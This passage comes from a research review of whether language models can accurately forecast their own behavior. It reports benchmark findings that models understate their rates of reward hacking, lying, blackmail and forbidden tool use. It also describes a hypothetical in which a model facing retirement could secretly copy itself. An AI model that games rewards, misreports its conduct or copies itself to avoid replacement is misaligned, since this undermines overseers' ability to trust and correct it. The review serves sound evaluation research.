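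These are selected replies, and the paper doesn't count how many fit each description. The pattern of zeros is consistent with them, though. The model gave 0 for itself and a higher number for the generic assistant in 27% of the paired answers, and did the reverse in only 3%. The prediction of 100 also shows that an estimated frequency can be as extreme as a policy, and is not necessarily more accurate.

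### Understating harmful behavior

If models answer with policies, their answers should lean toward what a good assistant would do. We can check this for each behavior using Blandfort and Pawar's final results. The table shows the signed bias in percentage points, where negative numbers mean understatement.

| Behavior | Asked about "you" | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to a user who objects | −8 | +5 |
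| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Making forbidden changes for airline customers | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks or lethal inaction | −33 | −17 |
| Transferring a customer to a human | −38 | −11 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 |
| Demographic gap in decisions | −2 | −5 |

For the six harmful behaviors at the top, answers about "you" were on average 15 points lower than answers about AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). For exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, answers about "you" were 7 points higher. Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general made little difference for the demographic gap, which can go in either direction, so neither a high nor a low number is flattering. Blandfort and Pawar had not preregistered this comparison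 and added it after seeing the final results, so it is descriptive.

Transfers to a human fit the pattern less well. Passing a customer to a colleague is hardly misconduct, yet the models put their own rate 27 points below the generic rate. They may treat a transfer as a failure to do the job. Questions about "you" may also pull answers toward 0 for reasons unrelated to looking good.

Asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" removes much of the understatement, but it doesn't improve accuracy on every measure. Averaged over all nine evaluations, the signed bias shrinks from −19 points to −7, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. On reward hacking, the models' predictions were nearly right on average for themselves but 31 points too high for AI agents in general. The mean absolute error, in which errors can't cancel, was 25 points for questions about "you" and 27 for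 the generic ones.

### Asking for honesty, offering cover and changing the tone

The obvious remedy is to ask explicitly for a forecast. One setting of Blandfort and Pawar's prompt told the model to respond with how it "would actually act in such a situation", not with what the questioner might want to hear. For each evaluation, they kept the setting that did better on the development conditions, but the final correlation was still only 0.04. Among the smaller models, choosing the better setting for every model and evaluation in hindsight would have added only 0.07 on average. A model that sincerely endorses a policy may still give that policy as its forecast of how it would act.

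Models might instead be able to predict their rates but not report them. Survey researchers use list experiments to let people admit something without exposing themselves. Respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Two groups get the same list, except that one group's also includes the sensitive item, and the difference between their average counts estimates how common the sensitive behavior is. Blandfort and Pawar adapted this method for the six smaller models on four evaluations, using about half of all their prediction calls. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior (−0.09 to +0.10). Promising the models anonymity didn't change their predictions of zero either.

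The researchers also tried randomized response, in which chance determines whether the respondent answers truthfully or gives a set reply, so that no single answer is an admission. This produced a correlation of 0.47 for one model on sycophancy. The signal came from how often the model gave the set reply, and the researchers needed other conditions to tell whether giving it more often meant more sycophancy or less.

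These results are evidence against deliberate concealment, but weaker evidence than the same results would be for people. Cover helps respondents who fear exposure, and a model may answer 0 for reasons unrelated to exposure. The results are also consistent with a policy reading, because a model that answers 0 because it "would not" do something would also leave that item out of its count.

Informal wording sometimes produced nonzero predictions. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the question in several tones, from bureaucratic to slang, and one version added the reassurance that models do this all the time. For Llama-3.3-70B on sycophancy, every version gave either constant zeros or numbers that didn't track its behavior. For Llama 4 Maverick on PropensityBench, slang with the reassurance produced nonzero predictions in 9 of 23 conditions and a correlation of 0.47 with behavior. The model gave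 similar answers when the researchers asked again, so its predictions were not random. But the repeats used the same 23 conditions, and with so few conditions, the correlation between unrelated predictions and behavior would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. One correlation of 0.47 is therefore not very surprising after trying several wordings. The same prompt gave constant zeros or noise for the other models with enough data to judge.

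Blandfort and Pawar also tried to get higher numbers from the models by discouraging answers of 0 or mentioning typical rates. The models then reported more of the behavior, but their correlations fell. An evaluator who judged these prompts by how much of the behavior the models reported would have thought the prompts were working.

### Naming the behavior

Blandfort and Pawar preceded the ordinary question about "you" with a full description of the measurement, including what would count as taking the action, but no test items. The correlation rose by 0.07 on exam accuracy but fell by 0.06 over all the cases they could compare, even though more information about a test should help a forecaster.

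The most striking change was on reward hacking. Models gave a range of answers to the ordinary question, but when the fuller account described the behavior as picking the wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction dropped from 75% to 0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%. Llama 4 Maverick went from 14 different answers to 2. On PropensityBench, five of the six smaller models answered exactly 0 in every condition, even after reading how the pressure would increase.

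Part of the drop may be legitimate. A model that first took the question to be about choosing the option with the most points could reasonably lower its estimate after learning that this option would be wrong. But zero is too low for these models as a group. When Blandfort and Pawar showed all twelve entries the exact questions, the predictions were 21 percentage points too low on average, so the measured rates must have averaged at least 21%. The drop looks more like a response to the word "wrong" than an improved forecast. This gives evaluators a trade-off, because defining the behavior precisely should remove one kind of mismatch but can push the model toward stating a policy.

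Some of the zeros cannot be decisions, however. Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models about all six by name, itself included. On PropensityBench, every model gave the same constant denial for every named model. Llama cannot decide what a GPT model will do, so its 0 for that model could instead reflect a norm or a reluctance to attribute misconduct to any named system. Only the question about AI agents in general produced graded answers that tracked behavior.

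### Does a policy answer hide self-knowledge?

If the models are answering with a statement of policy, that would explain why so many answers are low and why they stay the same across conditions. We still wouldn't know whether the models could do better if they understood the question as a request for a forecast. Blandfort and Pawar looked for this by comparing a model's answer about "you" with its answer about a generic assistant.

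Suppose other models give way on 40% of both law and history questions, while the model under test gives way on 50% in law and 30% in history. If asking about "you" brings out knowledge of this particular model, its answer about itself minus its generic answer should be larger in law than in history. Across conditions, this difference should correlate with the model's own rate minus the other models' average.

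Switching the subject to "you" changed the level of the answers but did not make them more specific to the model that gave them. The correlation was −0.02 with the description addressed to "you" and +0.02 with the third-person description. With the exact test items, the correlations were −0.03 and +0.05, respectively. All four 95% intervals include 0, and the highest upper bound is +0.13.

This test can't detect what a model knows about itself in the case at issue, where the model answers 0 about itself in every condition. The difference between its two answers is then just its generic answer with a minus sign, so any knowledge it might have used in a real forecast doesn't affect the result. When the description was addressed to "you", 72% of the answers were 0. The null result therefore shows that the answers models gave about themselves contain no detectable extra information about them,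 but it is weaker evidence about whether they could have given more informative answers.

A first-person question that a policy cannot answer avoids this problem. Blandfort and Pawar showed models two situations and asked which one would make them more likely to take the action. The models had to pick one, so they could not answer "I would not." On PropensityBench, where direct questions about "you" had produced only zeros, these choices had a correlation of 0.21 with behavior, so the models had some usable knowledge that their direct answers did not show. But asking for a rate for AI agents in general gave a correlation of 0.26 on the same evaluation, which suggests that this knowledge was about assistants in general. Across all evaluations, the forced choice did slightly better than the generic question (0.22 against 0.16), though comparing two situations may just be easier than estimating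 a rate.

Other explanations also fail to account fully for the poor predictions. Blandfort and Pawar checked whether models were picturing different situations from the ones in the test and found that this was not a general explanation. When models could see the exact items, they still predicted no better about themselves than about AI agents in general. Fine-tuning taught some models to make narrow self-predictions, so an inability to learn about themselves does not fully explain the problem.

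### A dispute about predicting emotions

Psychologists have argued over a similar problem in people. Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, had found that people overestimate how strongly future events will affect them, an error called the impact bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the research procedure caused part of this bias. Researchers asked people to imagine an event, such as an election result, and predict how happy they would feel "in general". After the event, they asked people how happy they felt in general, without mentioning the event. People might have thought the first question was about how they would feel when thinking of the election.

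Before the 2008 US presidential election, students predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. The wording of the question barely changed their predictions. On a 9-point scale, Obama supporters averaged 7.43 when asked about their happiness in general and 7.50 when asked about their happiness with Obama's election. The wording had a much larger effect when the researchers asked students how they felt after the election. When the question was about happiness in general, both camps had predicted more extreme feelings than they reported, and the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.30. When it was specifically about Obama's election, the overestimation disappeared and the correlation was 0.89.

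That 0.89 correlation overstates how well the students knew themselves, because it pools supporters of both candidates, and anyone who knew which candidate a student favored could have guessed much of the answer. In a later study about exam grades, the correlation for feelings specifically about the grade was only 0.31, although the students were still about right on average.

Levine and colleagues also asked people how they had understood the question. Of 99 students who had predicted their happiness "in general" after an election, 75% said they took it to mean their happiness when the result came to mind. In the exam study, the researchers tried to prevent this reading by asking one group, before the general question, how happy they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, the average overestimate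 of its effect fell from 1.94 points to 0.63. Across all grades, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness rose from 0.23 to 0.48, a difference just short of conventional significance.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, rejected the conclusion. They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving contradictory studies out of their meta-analysis, misclassifying and miscoding others, and merging conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. They also offered other explanations for the new experiments, including focalism, the tendency to think too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. The extra questions about the grade might have reduced focalism instead of clarifying what "in general" meant.

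Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that students who answered the extra questions expected to think about their grade just as much as the others did. That is a fair answer to the charge of focalism, but their earlier data don't fully explain the effect of the extra questions. In a separate group of students, those questions moved the average prediction by 1.46 points, and the change in how students said they understood the question accounted for only 0.14 of that. Either the multiple-choice items measured understanding poorly, or the extra questions changed predictions mostly in some other way.

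The meta-analysis covered 84 studies. People overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers later asked how they felt in general, and by 0.37 when the later question named the event. Wilson and Gilbert recalculated the second figure as 0.53 by excluding conditions designed to reduce the bias. Levine and colleagues showed that the mismatched general question still produced the larger error after such exclusions. So the mismatch inflates the bias, but how much bias remains without it depends on whose coding one accepts.

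The students misread the question by forecasting the wrong feeling, whereas a model that answers "I would not" may not be forecasting at all. Rewording the question also seems to have helped the students more than the models. Clarifying it reduced the students' overestimation and probably improved the correlation. Changing the subject from "you" to a generic assistant made models' answers less uniformly low, but any gain in correlation disappeared in the cleaner comparisons. Blandfort and Pawar inferred from the answers how models understood the question, without asking a follow-up like the one Levine and colleagues asked their students. A model's account of how it understood a question would be another self-report and would need checking in the same way.

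## Does the question describe the same situations as the test?

A sincere forecast can still look wrong if it covers different situations from the test. In 1977, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein made a similar point about people, arguing that attitudes predict behavior when researchers specify both for the same action, target, context and time. For example, a man's attitude to taking his bottles to the recycling point this Friday is a much better guide to whether he will do it than his general concern for the environment. Blandfort and Pawar cite this idea, the compatibility principle, as a forerunner of their own concern with mismatched reference classes.

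The question "Do you tend to stand by your answers?" specifies only an action. To make it match the test in the invented example, an evaluator would also have to specify the target (a correct answer to a quiz question), the context (a user who objects) and the time (the next reply).

Even a perfect answer to the general question is a poor guide to one specific behavior. Suppose an evaluator measures how readily many models give way in $k$ kinds of situation, puts the measurements on a common scale, and finds that any two kinds have a correlation of $\rho$. A model's general tendency is its average over all $k$ kinds. The correlation between that average and any single kind is

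$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

With ten kinds of situation and $\rho = 0.1$, the correlation is 0.44, and it falls toward 0.32 as the number of kinds grows. An evaluator who tested only one kind could mistake this low correlation for poor self-knowledge, even if every model had described its general tendency perfectly.

Research on people shows a similar difference. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) cites findings that broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviors, while the intention to do a specific thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it.

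### General traits and specific intentions

To see whether the same holds for language models, Kocielnik and colleagues gave eleven models, all since superseded, a standard questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also wrote more specific questions based on the theory of planned behavior. According to this theory, people form an intention from their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control, and the intention leads to the act. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a planned-behavior item asks whether it intends to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in "this card game".

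In the card game, one of four tasks, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some carry rewards and others carry penalties. In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, reads a conflicting opinion and answers again. In the honesty task, it answers factual questions, states its confidence, and then reviews that confidence. The last task is a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly someone associates social groups with stereotypes.

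For each task, the researchers wrote two versions of the specific questions, about opposite policies. For sycophancy, the policies were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. The researchers tested each model in 54 conditions, pairing each of 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt with both versions of the questions. Within each model, they then correlated how strongly it endorsed a policy in each condition with how well its behavior fitted that policy. Because the score is a correlation, a model could score 1 and still be badly wrong about how often it defers.

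When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior much better than the general ones. Their average correlation with behavior was 0.40 for the card game, sycophancy and honesty (95% interval 0.37 to 0.43), within the range of 0.25 to 0.50 found in people. Including the implicit bias task, where the correlation was negative, lowers the average to 0.25. On the first three tasks, the best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three had the wrong sign.

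The comparison with people favors the models. The human figures come from comparing different people, who usually act some time after stating their intentions. The models acted moments after answering, with their answers still in context.

The researchers then gave the questions and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. The table shows the results for the specific questions. The last two columns compare each model's answers, and its behavior, between the shared and separate conversations.

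| Task | Answers with behavior, shared conversation | Answers with behavior, separate conversations | Answers, shared with separate | Behavior, shared with separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The correlation between answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. It also remained for implicit bias, but it was negative. The more strongly a model said it intended to sort without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. An evaluator who knew about this reversal could use the answers to predict behavior, but one who took them at face value would be misled.

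Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. The researchers pooled answers about two policies, unbiased sorting and fast intuitive sorting, and adjusted the sign of the behavioral score to fit each policy. A model whose bias never changed and that always endorsed unbiased sorting more strongly could produce a stable negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the correlation also held when they analyzed differences between the two versions, which counts against this explanation.

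Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive average correlation across tasks in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Assigning the models characters to play made their answers more consistent between conversations but did little to improve their predictions. The correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty.

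### Foresight or consistency?

Asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the self-prophecy effect, or the mere-measurement effect. A woman who tells a caller that she will vote may vote partly because she said she would. Her prediction comes true, but it's poor evidence of what she would have done if nobody had called. Blandfort and Pawar include this effect in their list of ways a self-prediction experiment can go wrong.

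Making a prediction can affect a language model even more directly, because the prediction becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply. Suppose the invented assistant gives way in 30 of 100 ordinary conversations. When an evaluator first asks for a prediction, the assistant answers 0, then stands firm every time because its answer is still in the conversation. The prediction gets a perfect score, but the assistant still gives way in 30 of 100 conversations with customers who never ask for one.

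Something similar seems to have happened in the sycophancy task. The models gave fairly similar answers in both arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other. The researchers never told the models to be consistent, or that a task would follow the questions. A model may have matched its behavior to its answers without foresight, either by acting on what it had just said or by endorsing whatever policy the questions described and then following it. In the second case, the questions worked as a mild instruction.

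Suggestion may also explain some of the specific questions' advantage over the Big Five in a shared conversation, because the specific questions described a way to act in the coming task and the personality questions didn't. The honesty result is better evidence for the compatibility principle. In separate conversations, the specific questions still had a correlation of 0.53 with behavior on the honesty task, while no Big Five trait exceeded 0.07 on any task. Kocielnik and colleagues treat even the honesty result as provisional because the two honesty policies were not true opposites, which prevented a clean check of the difference between them.

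The sycophancy result is weaker evidence that models can't foresee their own deference. Within each model, the conditions differed only in temperature, seed, system prompt and the version of the questions, which the model no longer saw during the task. If those settings don't produce stable differences in behavior, the noise ceiling is near 0. But in Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, rates did differ reliably between school subjects, and the average correlation between direct self-predictions and behavior was still only 0.03.

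For tests meant to predict behavior after release, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking the questions and measuring the behavior in separate conversations. They warn that a safety audit in a single conversation could understate how sycophantic a model is.

### Questionnaires about character and preferences

Human personality questionnaires may ask about traits that don't describe language models well. To avoid this, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* about behaviors that differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five stable traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected replies to 20 ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample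 for the same traits.

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't explain this low figure, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The ratings were most reliable for guardedness, but the correlation for that trait was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

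These questions covered the same kinds of action as the test, but not the same situations. An item that begins "I tend to" covers everything a model does, while the test had only four prompts for each trait. A model might answer cautiously about medicine and freely about most other subjects. Contreras also wrote items that placed the same tendencies in specific scenarios. Models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the general ones (average correlation −0.07), so a general self-description may be a poor guide even to a model's answers about a particular case.

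Closer matching didn't help in this study, though. When Contreras used only the four prompts aimed at each trait, the average correlation was 0.01. Those ratings were few and unreliable, so this is weak evidence that matching makes no difference. Self-described verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. But the questions and the test also covered different actions here, because the verbosity items were mainly about disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers.

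Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026) matched questions and tests more carefully. They took statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting yourself in someone else's shoes when upset became a recommendation that people do so. For each of 155 statements, they generated 16 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and one option fits the statement while another opposes it. Three people checked each scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved.

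They then compared 25 models' agreement with the statements to the advice the same models gave. They excluded scenarios in which 70% or more of the people asked had preferred the same action, so that models wouldn't simply follow an obvious social norm. Every model rated its own impulsiveness below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

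That contrast is weaker evidence against the models' self-reports than it seems. A rating of 3 out of 7 expresses weak agreement with a statement and doesn't predict that the behavior will occur less than half the time. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. (All ten people who judged this scenario preferred to wait, so it was not part of the comparison with self-reports.) A model could recommend thinking before acting in most everyday cases and still recommend speed when delay has a downside. The same study also found that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others. This result is harder to explain away, because a general mismatch in scale or difficulty would affect all the models and wouldn't by itself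 change their ranking.

Stated preferences can predict behavior very well when the question and the test are almost the same. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute took 72 organizations and other entities and asked five unnamed frontier models which one they preferred in every possible pair. In separate queries, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that preferences fitted to some of seven models' paired choices predicted other choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy.

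The link between models' preferences and their behavior weakened as the test moved further from the question. Slama and colleagues counted how many times each model refused to give donation advice before complying, and found that models refused more when they liked the entities involved less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The researchers then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, two showed no clear relationship, and one tended to be less accurate for them. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks with tools, which also change the system being tested, the researchers found no effect, but they had too little data to detect a small one.

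This pattern fits the compatibility principle, but the weak results at the end are not failed self-predictions, because nobody asked the models whether they would answer reading questions more accurately for a favored cause. A model that prefers one charity but works equally hard for both hasn't contradicted itself, and most developers would want that behavior. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences on such tasks.

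### Were the models picturing other situations?

Even a question about a specific action can be read in different ways. The basic question in Blandfort and Pawar's study describes the situation only briefly, so a model might imagine a milder situation than the one in the benchmark and correctly predict how it would behave in that milder situation. If so, its answers should match its behavior in new scenarios written from the same description better than they match its behavior in the benchmark.

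To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 turn each description into concrete scenarios, some with several messages from the user. The models played through these scenarios, and a separate model judged whether they had taken the action. Most evaluations had 25 scenarios per condition, and each model played through each scenario twice.

| Evaluation | Correlation of answers with behavior in new scenarios | Correlation of answers with behavior in the benchmark |
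|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval (demographic gaps in decisions) | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Reward hacking (picking a wrong answer for points) | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| τ²-bench policy (forbidden changes for airline customers) | −0.14 | 0.47 |

DiscrimEval is the only one of these evaluations where the answers fitted the new scenarios better than the benchmark, so a mismatch may explain some of the error there. On reward hacking and airline policy, the answers fitted the benchmark better, which is the opposite of what a mismatch would produce. On sycophancy, all the correlations were close to 0. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that mismatched situations are not a general explanation for the poor predictions.

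These figures come from the six smaller models and the development conditions. In the final test, which used all twelve model entries and new conditions, the correlations between answers and benchmark behavior were −0.11 for DiscrimEval, 0.02 for reward hacking and 0.01 for airline policy. The differences in the table therefore depend on answers that had almost no predictive value in that test.

The check is also limited because GPT-5.5 wrote the scenarios for every model. The scenarios reflect GPT-5.5's interpretation of the description, and the model making the prediction may have interpreted it differently. Poor agreement with these scenarios can't rule out every other interpretation.

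The new scenarios may also have failed to provoke the behavior. Across all nine evaluations in the final test, the behavior's rate was on average 11 percentage points lower in the new scenarios than in the benchmark, and the correlation between the two rates was only 0.14. When rates stay near 0, there is little variation to predict, regardless of which situation the model's prediction was about.

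The scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction were hard to recreate. When GPT-5.5 saw only the abstract description, behavior in the scenarios it wrote correlated at 0.56 with behavior in the benchmark. When it also saw the exact prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. It copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the circumstances that led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all its versions of the lethal scenario, although their misconduct rates reached 85% in the original. Two scenarios can look alike to a reader and still produce very different behavior. This is also a reason for caution about the scenarios in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, which people checked for fit with their statements.

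A closer test would have each model describe the situations it is picturing before it answers, then measure its behavior in those situations. Evaluators can also avoid much of the problem by showing the model the exact test items. When Blandfort and Pawar did this with the smaller models, the predictions fit the benchmark better than scenarios modeled on those items, by 0.31 to 0.07 on sycophancy and 0.28 to 0.12 on reward hacking. The exact items leave the model little to imagine in short exchanges like these, but they show only the starting point when an agent works through many steps.

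## Is the model that answers the same system as the model that is measured?

Showing a model the exact test items specifies which situations its prediction covers, but not which system "you" refers to. Blandfort and Pawar say any self-prediction experiment assumes that the same model configuration answers the question and produces the behavior. They treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate identity and never scored a prediction made with reasoning off against behavior with reasoning on. The setting can change whether a model answers at all. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, refuses one of their questions about PropensityBench unless it reasons first.

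### What "you" can refer to

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask which entity, if any, has the beliefs and desires that people attribute to a chatbot. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. One is the model, meaning its architecture and its weights (the numbers set during training). Another is the hardware, although a company may process a conversation's successive messages in New York, Texas and California, and a single server handles many conversations at once. Much of the literature favors the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* ties the entity to the conversation's thread of memory, which can continue even if the company switches to another model.

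An evaluator has to decide whose behavior to count, though this doesn't require settling who has a mind. On Chalmers's view, the "you" that answers the question is not the one being tested, because the test happens in other conversations. Counting all behavior produced by the same weights avoids this problem, but Chalmers objects to treating the model as the speaker partly because the same weights behave very differently in different contexts. The rate of a behavior for "the weights" is therefore undefined until the evaluator specifies which system prompts and users to average over.

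Most people use a model through a product that combines its weights with a system prompt and often tools. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a system prompt that put accuracy first lowered GPT-6-Astra's failure rate by 24 points, so a predicted failure rate that was exactly right with the prompt would be 24 points too low without it.

Some products also route messages between a standard model and a reasoning model. Suppose the standard model gives way to 40% of objections, the reasoning model gives way to 10%, and the router sends 70% of messages to the standard model. If the router ignores the content of the messages, the product gives way to $0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 10 = 31\%$ of objections. If the reasoning model predicts 10%, its prediction is correct for itself but 21 points too low for the product.

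"You" can also refer to a persona, the character that a model adopts in a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to play a researcher, answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as one. When it was playing an engineer and was asked directly, it said it was a large language model but also an engineer. After the experimenters altered its internal activity to move it away from its usual assistant persona, it denied being a language model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the idea that such characters could have minds, while the philosopher Jonathan Birch regards them as illusions. Either way, a forecast the model makes while playing an engineer may be a poor guide to what it does as the default assistant.

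Defining "you" in the question can create a new mismatch. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with a different unit, such as its persona or its model family, can change its actions as much as giving it different goals. If an evaluator includes the definition in the question but not in the test, the system that answers may therefore differ from the system that is measured.

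On the broadest interpretation, a question about the model's behavior refers to AI assistants in general. If a model has learned from its training text that assistants give way about 20% of the time, it may give that figure even when its own rate is 45%. The estimate would be sound for assistants in general, but the model would still have failed to predict itself if the evaluator had made clear which model the question was about.

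### Models that don't know which model they are

Models may be unable to tell reliably whether they are the model being measured. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, allowing several guesses with a probability for each. The models identified their family (such as Claude or ChatGPT) but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). Variengien describes these as quick experimental results.

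Models don't always name even their own family correctly. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT and that Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt in Chinese. These models are older than the ones Variengien tested, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The hosting service may matter too. In *Who do LLMs self identify as*, self-identification rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were significantly higher through Google's service than through Anthropic's own, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear difference.

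Variengien accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and gave them no system prompt. In an ordinary chat interface, the system prompt includes the model's name and version, so the models in this experiment lacked information that the corresponding products have.

A model that is unsure of its identity can make a sensible prediction that is wrong about every model it might be. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be an older version that gives way half the time and a newer one that gives way 10% of the time. Under squared error, its best answer is 30%, which is 20 points off for both versions. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating the model's name and version in both the question and the test. That helps only if the model knows something about that version, and a new model's training data will contain little or nothing about its own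 behavior after release.

Variengien also asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale combining many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Claude's lowest tier and, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Fable is one of two models at the top of the index. Variengien concludes that recent models underestimate their capabilities. They could still be overconfident about particular tasks.

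Part of that underestimate could come from the choice of measure, since a model may not know what counts as a high score on the index today. Variengien gave models web access and let them write code to test themselves, which should have helped them fill that gap, but the models' estimates barely changed. Most of the change came not from their tests but from working out when their training data ended and assuming that they must be a model released later. Variengien suggests that what models believe about themselves may come more from text about earlier frontier models than from their own behavior. If so, Fable's estimate might be fairly accurate for a model from a year or two ago.

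A related underestimate appears in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), where GPT-5 answered 76% of a benchmark's factual questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Confusion about identity is a less likely explanation here, because a model doesn't need to know its version number to judge whether it can recall a fact.

### From a chat answer to an agent's conduct

An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and structures its planning. Evaluators often ask the bare model questions and draw conclusions about the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that this requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the model's responses to described situations carry over to its behavior in real ones when it has a scaffold.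 The second, situation-generalization, is that evaluators can generalize its behavior across the relevant real situations with enough confidence.

They illustrate the first assumption with an imaginary model at an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short description in which it has found an email about its retirement tomorrow, its replacement has had more safety training, and it could secretly copy itself. It then has to answer whether it will. In the agent version, the model receives a jumble of chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about upgrading to a new model, and a folder with deployment instructions. The agent would have to work out for itself that the upgrade will replace it, and come up with the idea of making a copy.

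The two systems therefore have different inputs and outputs. The questionnaire offers two answers, while an agent may be able to do anything a remote worker can do with a keyboard and mouse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that the systems differ in how they interact with their surroundings and in their internal processing. Scaffold-generalization holds only if behavior stays the same despite all of these differences.

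That is a good reason to doubt the assumption, but a difference in inputs doesn't always change what a model does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their reasoning and the evidence they cite are preliminary, and that the question remains open. Their argument also applies less directly to forecasts than to choices. A chat model that refuses to copy itself in a questionnaire could still correctly predict that an agent built on it would do so in 5% of runs. The chat model would need to anticipate what the scaffold will change, but it wouldn't need to behave like the agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt this too, arguing that questionnaires rely on strong assumptions that models can and will report accurately what they would do.

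Blandfort and Pawar's results can't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the models' predictions were already too inaccurate in short exchanges for a scaffold to make them much worse. Direct predictions had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.06 with behavior on the three evaluations built from exam questions. The correlations were similar, at 0.00, 0.01 and 0.08, on the three measures from PropensityBench and τ²-bench, where models use tools over many steps.

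A direct test would keep the weights fixed and present the same situations to the model in several forms, from a written description to a full working environment with tools. If the model's answers to the written descriptions predicted the agent's rates about as well as the noise ceiling allows, that would support scaffold-generalization for those situations. Evaluators could also question the agent inside its scaffold, with its tools and instructions in place. If its predictions were much better there, the earlier error would have come largely from questioning the wrong system. Testing the situation assumption would require another set of situations, chosen to represent real use and left out of the questionnaire.

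### Training a model to describe itself also changes it

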